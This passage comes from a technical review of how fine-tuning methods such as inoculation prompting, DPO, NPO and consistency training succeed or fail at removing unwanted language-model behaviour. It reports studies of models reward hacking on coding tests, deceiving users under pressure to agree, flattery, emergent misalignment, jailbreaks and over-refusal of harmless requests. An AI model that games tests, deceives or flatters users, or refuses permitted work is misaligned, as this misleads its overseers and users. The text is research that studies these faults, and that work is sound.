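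Developers who write warnings should therefore be careful about what the warnings imply. "AI assistants often cheat on tests, and this is dangerous" presents cheating as bad but also as normal for an assistant. We can still only guess at the effect of such a sentence, because Hu and colleagues compared different claims about Claude's behaviour, not approval with disapproval.

More realistic post-training removed the increase in the worst behaviour, such as overwriting the code that checks a program. Some milder effects remained, more often after reinforcement learning than after SFT. In another experiment, SFT first reduced reasoning about reward to very low levels. When the researchers then rewarded cheating in a toy environment, this reasoning became much more common in models earlier trained on documents saying that Claude cheats. The documents may have left a tendency that ordinary tests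 did not detect. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary, and the two document sets were unusually large, at 92 million and 150 million tokens.

### Correct answers with the wrong reasoning

A training set can also include unintended discussion of a behaviour, in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass them all only by cheating, that is, by adding a special case for the wrong one. When the system prompt encouraged this, the model cheated 28% of the time.

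The researchers sampled ten responses to each problem and kept only honest solutions, which left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned the model on these without the system prompt, and it cheated significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind. It cheated less when they kept the system prompt in the training data.

Every answer in the training set was honest, but half of the examples mentioned the test cases in the reasoning. The model stated an intention to pass the tests in 32% of examples and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the task is to find the smallest of three numbers. The model considers working around the incorrect test in its reasoning, but then writes the correct function.

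Let *q* be the probability that the model's reasoning turns to passing the tests. Its overall rate of cheating is

*p*(cheat) = *q* · *p*(cheat | tests in mind) + (1 − *q*) · *p*(cheat | tests not in mind).

Suppose training raises *q* from 10% to 50% and halves how often the model cheats when it has the tests in mind, from 60% to 30%. When it doesn't have them in mind, it still cheats 2% of the time. Overall cheating then rises from about 8% to 16%, despite the halving. If *q* was already 90% and stays there, the same halving lowers overall cheating from about 54% to 27%.

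These numbers are invented, but the results fit the pattern. The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated at high rates. In every model, removing the system prompt from the training data led to more cheating than keeping it.

The experiment doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the effect. Training on the answers alone would test this directly, and Azarbal and colleagues agree that such a test would be valuable. Some of the effect in GPT-4o-mini might come from subtle statistical traces that only a copy of the same model picks up, but these traces can't explain the results in the other models.

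Kutasov and colleagues used the same procedure for the opposite purpose when they removed their instruction about ethical reasoning before training Claude. In both cases, the model seems to have learned the way of thinking the removed instruction had encouraged.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to training examples that already contain it, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. This is the reverse of what Azarbal and colleagues did.

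In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish". Without the prompt, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. In a more practical test, they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This greatly reduced emergent misalignment, but the model still wrote insecure code without the prompt, perhaps because the prompt described malice in general rather than faulty code.

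In the proposed mechanism, the SFT gradient shrinks as the trained token becomes more probable. If a prompt raises the probability of a bad answer from 1% to 90%, the gradient on its logit falls from 0.99 to 0.10. Because the prompt has already made the answer likely, training on it should change the model's general behaviour less.

By this account, the prompt has to make the bad answer more likely, and the evidence mostly supports this. Tan and colleagues found that a similar prompt that didn't mention faulty code gave no protection. They also taught a small Qwen model that Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. An equivalent test with Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked much less well. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that several standard prompts often failed to bring out bad medical advice or broad misalignment, possibly because the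 model refuses to comply before fine-tuning.

The main rival explanation is that the model ties the behaviour to the prompt, in which case any distinctive prompt should work. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on openly malicious advice. Another model then scored its answers for evil from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after ordinary training and 31.6 when each training example included one of three prompts asking for evil. Using neutral instructions or random sentences instead left about 95% of the effect.

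Tying the behaviour to a context still seems to explain part of the effect, since most of the remaining evil disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. Grant and colleagues also found that inoculation brought the gradient close to zero along a direction in the activations associated with evil. But removing that part of the gradient left the protection intact, so the near-zero gradient can't be the whole mechanism.

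Inoculation mainly prevents a model from learning bad behaviour. It can stop bad examples from making an existing fault worse, but it is a poor way to remove the fault. When the model was already strongly evil, further training on the same data with inoculation lowered its evil score by only 0.7 points more than training without it. Single fixed prompts did somewhat better on a milder version of the model, lowering its score of 34.3 by 8.7 points on average.

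Enkhbayar's results probably differ from Tan and colleagues' because Enkhbayar's model learned to write the warning and could then produce its own cue. Every output of that model contained the warning, so the trained responses must have included it. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the inoculation prompt was in the system message, and the model never learned to write it.

### Which prompts bring the behaviour back

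The weakness of inoculation is that the behaviour can return if a later prompt resembles the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, along with 3,000 ordinary examples, under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, models trained on this data gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Most of the inoculated models did so 1% of the time or less without a system prompt, but nearly always when the researchers put the training prompt back.

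"When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona out, as did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which asks for the opposite. Results varied greatly between training runs. With the request to be funny, the persona appeared 0% of the time in some models and 90% in others. A different inoculation prompt, about answering like a well-known twentieth-century person, worked better, and only very similar prompts brought the persona back.

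Models inoculated during training on insecure code also gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did this. These controls matter because an explicit instruction to be evil can make a model misbehave whatever its training.

Explaining the bad behaviour in the user's message had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The models almost never gave misaligned answers to plain questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class, even though the prompt included a statement that the answer would contain no intentional errors. GPT-4o showed almost none of this effect.

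The risk was lower when the training responses came from the model itself or from a model that had reasoned before answering. In the next experiment, the models learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions when the prompt asked for wrong answers. The table shows how often they gave misaligned answers to other questions when given the training prompt again.

| Model | Source of the training responses | Misaligned answers |
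|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, with its reasoning deleted | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, with its reasoning included | 3.1% |

When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own responses, the similar and opposite prompts no longer produced any misaligned answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 also improved, and most of the improvement remained after the researchers deleted the reasoning text, so that text accounted for only part of it. Training on a model's own responses isn't a reliable fix, though, because it made little difference for Qwen3-32B.

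These conditions may help explain why inoculation has worked well in practice. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues used it to reduce emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in realistic reinforcement learning, where the model learned from its own attempts and reasoned throughout. But MacDiarmid and colleagues tested the models without the inoculation prompt, so their results don't show how the models would have behaved with it.

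Opposite prompts may work as triggers because they share words with the training prompt, and nothing in the training data pairs those words with good behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar effect with an invented token that marked a training environment as quarantined. Negating the prompt often still brought out bad behaviour, and even prompts about a sandbox or a simulation raised misalignment.

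*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a remedy much like adding counterexamples. It uses the inoculation prompt only on examples that contain the unwanted trait. Clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements and negated versions of the inoculation prompt, so the same words also appear alongside good behaviour. The paper reports that this narrows the set of prompts that bring the trait back.

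### Repeating a failed action without any training

A similar problem can arise without any change to the model's weights. When an AI agent calls a tool incorrectly, the software running it usually adds the failed call and the error message to the context, then prompts the model to continue. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that this record made six small models more likely to repeat the failed call. With four possible calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards.

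To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that didn't say whether the call had worked. The change in the call's log probability then splits into two parts:

total change = (neutral reply − before the call) + (error message − neutral reply).

The first part measures the effect of having the call in the context, and the second measures the effect of learning that it failed. The first part accounted for 83% of the overall effect. The error message sometimes made the model slightly less likely to repeat the failed call, but not enough to offset the tendency to copy it.

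In Enkhbayar's experiment, SFT changes the weights to make text that came with a warning more likely, whereas here the model copies from its context and the effect lasts only while the text is in the context. In both cases, saying that something is wrong does little to offset the effect of showing it.

Telling the model not to repeat the failed call didn't help. Deleting the call and starting again made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because it restored the context that had led to the mistake. Replacing the call with a description of the error removed 76% of the copying effect. The effect weakened with model size, and the largest model Gumaan tested had only 1.7 billion parameters, so it may be weaker in much larger models.

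## Does penalising the bad answer directly work better?

A developer who has examples of a bad response can train the model to give that response a lower probability, rather than attaching warnings to the examples. SFT on counterexamples lowers this probability only indirectly. How well a direct penalty works depends on how strong it is and on what the model writes instead.

### How hard to push

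The simplest penalty is gradient ascent, which reverses SFT by lowering the log probability of the bad response. If that response is a single token with probability *b*, each update pushes its score down in proportion to 1 − *b*, so the push gets stronger as the response becomes rarer and doesn't fade when the response is almost gone. An answer that the model gives 90% of the time gets a push of 0.10, while one that it gives 1% of the time gets a push of 0.99.

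*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used gradient ascent to make a Llama 2 chat model forget facts about fictional authors. The model soon lost its general abilities and wrote gibberish.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed a penalty that does fade. They add it to the ordinary SFT loss with a weight α:

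loss = −log *p*(good) − α log(1 − *p*(bad)).

The penalty lowers the bad token's score in proportion to α times the token's probability, so it is strong for common faults and weak for rare ones. The table shows the effect of one update with α = 1 on the professor example, using the same starting probabilities and step size as before.

| Answer | Before | After SFT alone | After SFT with the penalty |
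|---|---|---|---|
| Agree (bad) | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Disagree (good) | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Something else | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The penalty removes far more of the agreement, but "something else" triples. The score of "something else" now rises too. Welleck and colleagues show that this happens at α = 1 whenever the bad token's probability is above one half. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises the method because it can make irrelevant tokens more likely.

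Welleck and colleagues designed unlikelihood training to stop models repeating themselves. They also applied the penalty to text the model had generated, which addresses mistakes that SFT on fixed responses never does. A program can easily find a repeated phrase and penalise its tokens. Flattery is harder to penalise this way because most of the words in a flattering reply are also needed in a good one.

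DPO avoids having to choose tokens by comparing whole responses. It keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training, with probabilities *p*₀, and measures how much more likely each response *y* to a prompt *x* has become:

*r*(*y*) = log [*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*₀(*y* | *x*)].

The loss that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced is

DPO loss = −log σ(β[*r*(good) − *r*(bad)]),

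where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*t*)) and β controls how soon the loss levels off. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues derived from DPO, drops the good response:

NPO loss = (2/β) log(1 + exp(β*r*(bad))).

DPO and NPO both use the gradient-ascent push but multiply it by a weight. DPO's weight shrinks as the gap between the two responses grows, and NPO's shrinks as the bad response becomes less likely than it was at the start. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without the weight could make a model's text degenerate.

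Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point at a steady rate, while NPO moves them only logarithmically. In the tests on invented authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the facts to be kept made the model forget a tenth of the authors convincingly while preserving most of its abilities. The researchers were surprised that training on the facts to be kept also improved the forgetting. They suggest that this training preserves the model's general way of answering, so the penalty mainly removes specific facts.

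### When the good answer falls too

The DPO loss depends only on how likely the good response is relative to the bad one. The loss can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the bad one's probability drops by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to other responses.

This can happen to a single-token answer because training can't move each token's score separately. A language model computes the scores by multiplying one internal vector by a different vector for each token, so changing the internal vector moves many scores at once. Suppose the professor asks whether his false sum is right, and the developer prefers "No" to the needlessly blunt "Never". Suppose the token vectors differ only in how negative the word is, with "Never" at 2, "No" at 1 and "Yes" at −1. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training has to make the internal vector less negative. One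 unit of change lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, and raises that of "Yes" by 1.

| | Before | After, with separate scores | After, with the shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| "Never" (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| "Yes" | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| DPO loss with β = 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The loss is the same in both outcomes, but in the last column the model agrees with the professor about half the time.

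In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". They trained three models to agree or disagree with statements in one token, first using SFT on the preferred answers and then DPO on a single prompt. When they used DPO to train OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", some of the gains went to "No" and "Never".

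Displacement isn't always harmful. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it moved mainly to the same word with a lowercase first letter or a space in front. The 0.03 is the lowest point during training, averaged over ten prompts, so it doesn't show where a finished model would end up. The result does show that displacement can happen without long responses or a large dataset, which were causes proposed in earlier explanations.

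### Training a model to refuse made it refuse less

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues tried to use DPO to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a refusal counted as better than an answer. If both responses were refusals or neither was, another model chose the better one. After training, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B. It fell by similar amounts on held-out requests.

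The models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. These pairs don't work as counterexamples, because the rejected response doesn't show the unwanted behaviour. Training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a very similar one, and the probability moved to compliance, much as it moved from "No" to "Yes".

To predict which pairs will do this, Razin and colleagues compare the internal vectors that the model computes as it reads each response. Let *H*⁺ be the sum of these vectors over the preferred response and *H*⁻ the sum over the rejected one. Their similarity score is

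CHES = *H*⁺ · *H*⁻ − *H*⁺ · *H*⁺,

short for centred hidden embedding similarity. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly, so pushing one down tends to drag the other down with it. They tested the score on general preference data by training on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more the preferred responses lost probability. Counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this.

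They then kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, and DPO now raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the rate fall again. Adding an SFT term for the preferred response also kept the refusal rate from falling, though it raised the rate less than filtering did.

Having to filter out 95% of a dataset is a serious drawback, and a simpler check may prevent much of the problem. Pairs in which both responses refused, or both complied, tended to have high scores, and training on either type alone lowered the refusal rate. A developer can look for such pairs without computing any vectors. The score also predicts only that the preferred response will lose probability, not which responses will gain it, so it can't distinguish a harmless change of wording from a dangerous one.

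### Penalising an answer the model rarely gives

Ren and Sutherland studied a related problem called the squeezing effect. When gradient ascent pushes down one token, it raises the score of each other token in proportion to that other token's current probability. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gains the most, even if it is also bad.

Suppose a developer collects flattering replies from another model and penalises them. The model in training flatters the professor differently and almost never uses the other model's wording. The table shows one gradient-ascent update with step size 1, again treating each reply as a single token.

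| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own flattery | 0.90 | 0.957 |
| A correction (good) | 0.07 | 0.032 |
| Something else | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| The other model's flattery (penalised) | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The penalised reply could lose only one percentage point of probability, but the model's own flattery gained almost six, mostly from the good reply. DPO also raises the probability of the good response, which cancels this effect while the two responses share the same opening words. Once they diverge, DPO penalises tokens in a context that the good response never reaches, and the training pair doesn't show a better continuation from there.

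The weight in DPO doesn't prevent this at the start of training. It depends on how much a response's probability has changed relative to the frozen copy, so a response that was one in a million before training gets the same initial weight as one that was almost certain. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as input, also attributes squeezing to rejected answers that the model could already rule out easily.

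When Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on small language models, every type of response they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones. Meanwhile, the tokens the model ranked first at each position quickly became more likely, with their total log probability rising from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

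Their remedy is to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when the penalty starts. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's responses 69% of the time and Claude preferred them 60%. But most rejected responses in that data were reasonable answers that someone liked slightly less. To remove flattery this way, a developer would first have to train the model to flatter, and the experiment doesn't show that the later penalty would fully undo that.

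Another way to avoid penalising unlikely responses is to use ones the model wrote itself. This isn't enough on its own, because the models in Razin and colleagues' experiment wrote the responses in their own refusal pairs, and the refusal rate still fell. Human-labelled pairs written by a range of other models caused no displacement in the same experiment. How the two responses in a pair differ seems to matter at least as much as who wrote them.

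The squeezing calculation covers only a single update. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) cautions that over a whole training run, the updates on good examples can change where the probability goes.

### Learning from what the model must not write

A penalty also has to show the model the text it should avoid. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) tests whether a model can later use information it has seen only in penalised text.

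He trained Pythia-160M, a very small model, on 2,560 passwords, each a string of 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26. He used DPO to train it to prefer random strings to these passwords after the prefix "regular". He then trained it to write 95% of the passwords after the prefix "reverse", while continuing the DPO. The model had seen the remaining 5% only as text to avoid, but after "reverse" it gave their tokens a probability 13% higher than chance on average (about 4.3% instead of 3.8%).

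The effect appeared consistently over eight runs, but it is small, and to get it Roger had to use the two prefixes and freeze half the network during part of the training. He also measured the passwords when they were most likely, although random strings measured the same way stayed slightly below chance.

This early result is a reason to keep real passwords and unpatched security holes out of penalised examples. It matters less for flattery, which every language model has learned from its pretraining text. Roger distinguishes his result from ordinary jailbreaks, which usually bring out things the model could write before the penalty.

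### A penalty compared with a better answer

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) compared penalties with SFT on a behaviour much like the professor example. It used two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on its R1 model's outputs. A system prompt told the model that its most important goal was to keep the user happy by agreeing. The user then asked, for example, which Australian town Japan bombed in February 1942, and suggested Sydney. Without the system prompt and the suggestion, the model correctly answered Darwin.

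They recorded the model's answer to each question with and without this pressure, and kept the pair only if the model answered correctly without pressure and asserted the user's error under it. A smaller set of examples came from prompts that gave the model a role with a reason to lie, such as a company spokesperson. The resulting contrastive set isolates the switch from honesty to deception, because the model can demonstrably give the right answer.

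They trained each model on 500 of these pairs. NPO and DPO both penalised the deceptive answers, and DPO also used the honest ones as preferred responses. A third method, counterfactual distillation, is SFT on counterexamples. It keeps the pressure in the prompt and trains the model on the reasoning and answer it gave without pressure. Their own method, PACT, uses the same target but adds a few sentences to the start of the reasoning, in which the model notes the pressure and decides to answer honestly anyway. PACT also trains on the original model's responses under harmless system prompts.

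The table shows the share of held-out questions on which the model deceived the user in at least one of three answers. The retention score runs from 0 to 1 and combines general knowledge, maths, following harmless instructions, keeping secrets and mentioning the pressure in the reasoning. A severe loss on any one of these lowers the overall score.

| Training | Deceptive, DeepSeek | Deceptive, QwQ | Retention, DeepSeek | Retention, QwQ |
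|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 66.6% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 25.0% | 2.5% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| DPO | 2.5% | 5.5% | At most 0.29 | At most 0.82 |
| Counterfactual distillation | 2.5% | 0.7% | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| PACT | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.97 | 0.99 |

At its usual setting, NPO did little damage, but the DeepSeek model still answered a quarter of the questions deceptively. On QwQ, it removed most of the false claims but often left the flattery. In 20 of 25 answers that Tang and Khanna checked, the model no longer asserted the user's wrong guess but still praised it, for instance by calling it very close. NPO penalises the old answer without specifying a good one, and praising the guess without asserting it was apparently the nearest alternative.

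At the usual setting, β = 0.1, the penalty can also fade too early on long responses. NPO's penalty depends on the probability of the whole response, and these responses were about 500 tokens long. If each token becomes just 15% less likely, the whole response becomes so improbable that the penalty's weight falls below a thousandth. In Tang and Khanna's runs, the penalty had nearly vanished after 50 of the 500 training steps. Small changes of wording could cause this while leaving the deception intact.

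Rescaling the penalty to depend on the average change per token made it last longer but caused worse damage. At one setting, NPO made both models produce jumbled tokens under pressure. They still answered normally without pressure, because the NPO runs included ordinary training on the honest answers there. The DPO runs had no such training and ruined the models' answers both with and without pressure. An intermediate NPO setting worked quite well on QwQ, but the DeepSeek model wrote fluent sentences about correcting its own corrections and never answered the question. It deceived users on only 1.7% of questions, so this would have counted as a success on a test that measured only deception.

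Even at the usual setting, DPO lowered the DeepSeek model's score on a broad knowledge test by 5.7 percentage points. Tang and Khanna attribute all of this damage to penalties lowering the probability of the bad response without specifying which responses should become more likely instead, so the outcome depends on the model. DPO's training data does include a good response, but Razin and colleagues showed that its loss can fall without that response becoming more likely.

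These comparisons rest on one training run per method, and the methods that needed a deceptive answer to train on used fewer of the role-play examples. But the difference between NPO and distillation on the DeepSeek model is too large for chance in the test questions to explain. In 44 cases, NPO left a deceptive answer that distillation removed, and the reverse never happened.

### Why the model's own reasoning made a better target

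Tang and Khanna also tried SFT on correct reference answers without reasoning, which they describe as Wei and colleagues' recipe. This removed the deception about as well as distillation did. But the models learned to skip reasoning on other tasks too, and their accuracy on school maths problems fell from about 94% to 37% for one model and 76% for the other.

Training on the model's own honest answer with the reasoning deleted was less harmful, but QwQ's maths accuracy still fell to 79%. An automatic check flagged 8.0% of its held-out answers as deceptive, compared with 1.0% when the reasoning was included. So part of the damage came from removing the reasoning, and part from using somebody else's answer. The experiment had no reference answers with equally full reasoning, so we can't tell from it how much difference it makes on its own that the model wrote the answer.

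Training on unchanged copies of the model's unpressured reasoning caused a different problem. That reasoning never mentions the system prompt, and the models learned to ignore system prompts in general. They kept 2 of the 30 secrets users asked them to keep, down from 27 or 28 before training. QwQ had always obeyed an instruction not to use commas, but after training it obeyed 20% of the time. Tests of maths and general knowledge did not detect this because they contain no system prompt.

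PACT needed both of its additions to avoid the problem. With only the sentences about the pressure, QwQ kept 9 secrets. With only the harmless system prompts, it kept 26, but its reasoning under pressure mentioned the user 40% of the time, down from nearly always. With both, it kept 28 secrets and mentioned the user 99% of the time.

PACT's one remaining side effect was that it made the models less willing to accept correct suggestions from users. For the DeepSeek model, agreement with correct suggestions fell from 88.9% to 52.8%. Most of the drop came on questions the model couldn't answer by itself, where it had no way to tell a good suggestion from a bad one. Refusing to defer on those questions is arguably honest, but it makes the model less useful to a user who knows more than it does.

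None of this removed the behaviour. After PACT, ten training steps on deceptive answers to new questions brought the flagged rate back above 70% in both models. The same ten steps made the original models deceptive on only 44% and 31% of the questions they had answered honestly, so much of the increase after PACT was probably old behaviour returning rather than new learning. By contrast, a hundred steps on ordinary honest answers barely changed the models trained with distillation.

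### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

Reinforcement learning penalises bad responses that the model itself writes, which avoids the mismatch behind the squeezing example. It also reinforces the model's own good responses as alternatives.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then tested the models on versions with different rules or a different visual appearance. Models trained with reinforcement learning did much better on these versions than models trained with SFT, which had largely memorised the original rules. But the models needed some SFT before reinforcement learning would work, because their output format was otherwise too unstable.

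Other evidence suggests that the data explain part of this advantage. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the SFT data to try to close the gap in models that read images. It also cites earlier work in which small models trained with SFT on another model's outputs reasoned better than ones trained with reinforcement learning. Tang and Khanna's results also support this explanation, since SFT transferred well once its targets came from the model itself. Without the system prompt that asked for agreement, the DeepSeek model's deception rate on new questions fell from 16.9% to 3.9% after distillation, but was 18.5% after NPO.

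Both studies of generalisation tested whether models learned a skill, and suppressing a fault raises an extra difficulty. Suppose the model earns a reward of 1 for a good response and 0 for one that shows the fault, which it does with probability *b*. The average push on the fault's score is then

*b*(1 − *b*).

This is 0.25 when the fault appears half the time, but only about 0.01 when it appears 1% of the time. Many current methods compare several attempts at the same prompt. At a fault rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no failure, so the model learns nothing about the fault from them. The training signal is also weak when nearly every attempt has the fault, because few good attempts remain to reward.

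Reinforcement learning is also subject to the other problems. In Cruz and colleagues' experiments, it favoured easily detected cues much as SFT does. MacDiarmid and colleagues also used reinforcement learning for the safety training that left their models misaligned in agent tasks. Ren notes that common versions of it also lower the probability of bad responses, so some squeezing can still occur. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that DPO and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers both made confident errors more common in Mistral and Llama models, by up to 13.7 times. That would be consistent with probability concentrating on each model's most likely answers, but comparing finished models can't establish the cause.

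## When do counterexamples work, and how can a developer find out why they failed?

Wei and colleagues used counterexamples to teach large models to reject a professor's false sums. Filtering out claims that the model misjudged on its own seems to have been crucial. A 62-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data rejected nearly all the false sums, but it behaved erratically when the researchers left the misjudged claims in.

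Even with the filter, the training had less effect on questions with no correct answer, such as political ones, where the models repeated the user's view only 4.7% to 10.0% less often than before. The researchers also didn't test whether the models still agreed with users whose sums were right, because the models couldn't reliably recognise correct sums even when no user gave an opinion.

### The same recipe on newer models

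The recipe worked best on SmolLM, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* also tested the trained model under a second prompt, in which it had to give its own answer and predict what percentage of people would answer "true". Training never used this prompt, but sycophancy still fell from 27% to 2%.

Pinpoint tuning, which updates only the attention heads that seem to cause the sycophancy, did much worse under the second prompt. It used the same questions and cut sycophancy from 24% to 3% under the prompt used in training. Under the second prompt, 19% of answers still changed with the user's opinion, and accuracy fell by 12 percentage points with the opinion present and 15 without it. The study used 100 test questions and one training run per method, but these drops are large.

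Results on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, were mixed. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, used Wei and colleagues' recipe as a baseline for their own method. After training, the model's rate of choosing the user's view fell from 91% to 49% on survey questions about language research, but only from 90% to 80% on philosophy questions. On 27 separate open-ended questions, the model chose the flattering response 13 times after training, up from 10 before, which is weak evidence of harm because the sample is so small.

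The model may also have learned to guess. Its accuracy on the neutral half of the open-ended set fell from 69% to 50%, the accuracy expected from choosing between two responses at random. A developer can't tell from a fall to 49% on a two-option survey whether a model is ignoring the user or picking at random.

The recipe had the least effect on hard mathematics. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered 501 problems from 2025 competitions so that each called for a proof of a false statement. GPT-5, the least sycophantic of the eleven models they tested, still tried to prove 29% of the false statements. Fine-tuning the small model Qwen3-4B on good responses reduced how often it did this only from 55.5% to 50.9%, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points on each figure.

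Wei and colleagues' condition may explain some of this. Spotting a subtle flaw in an olympiad problem is harder than judging whether a film review is positive. On the proof problems, Qwen3-4B accepted the false version 44% of the time when it could solve the original and 67% when it couldn't. Petrov and colleagues point out that the model could usually disprove the false statements when asked to. But asking it to disprove a statement reveals that the statement is false, so this doesn't show that the model could have recognised the falsehood without that hint.

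### Using the model's own answer as the target

Consistency training does not need labelled answers. In one version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers a question that includes no user opinion. SFT then trains it to give the same answer when the user adds an opinion, such as "I like answer A".

Irpan and colleagues also tried matching the model's activations instead of its words. Activation consistency training (ACT) minimises the average of

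‖*h*(prompt with cue) − *h*₀(prompt without cue)‖²

over the layers of the network and the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. Here *h* is the activation vector of the model in training, and *h*₀ comes from the model as it was before training.

Without any training, copying activations from the plain prompt into Gemma 2 2B while it read the prompt with the cue raised the rate at which it avoided the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Training with ACT raised the rate to only 64%, less than half of the gain from copying activations.

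The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong suggestion on general knowledge questions.

| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT | DPO | SFT on an older model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
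| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% | 81.4% |

BCT helped every model, but the models still gave many wrong answers. Some of these are probably ordinary mistakes, since a model can pick the option the user suggested without being influenced by the suggestion.

DPO made Gemini 2.5 Flash much more sycophantic. In each training pair, the preferred response was the model's answer without the cue, and the rejected response was its answer with the cue. Gemini already resisted most wrong suggestions, so many pairs may have contained two good answers, like the pairs of refusals that made models refuse less. Irpan and colleagues don't test this explanation.

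Training on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, lowered Gemini's accuracy on the plain questions from 90.3% to 66.4%, while BCT lowered it only to 89.1%. This agrees with the contrastive unlearning study, in which a model's own honest reasoning was a safer training target than reference answers.

Consistency training only works if the model behaves well without the cue. If its answer without the cue is wrong, the method trains it to give the same wrong answer when the cue is present. The method also helps little with faults like blackmail in a honeypot, because the temptation is the whole scenario and removing it leaves no question to answer. Gupta and colleagues also found that a model can become consistent by ignoring helpful hints along with misleading ones.

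### How to word the good response

Irpan and colleagues also used BCT against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In one test, the success rate of attacks on Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But in another, Gemini went from answering 98.1% of harmless requests that looked suspicious to answering 73.1%. The researchers had left out the usual training examples of a model answering such requests.

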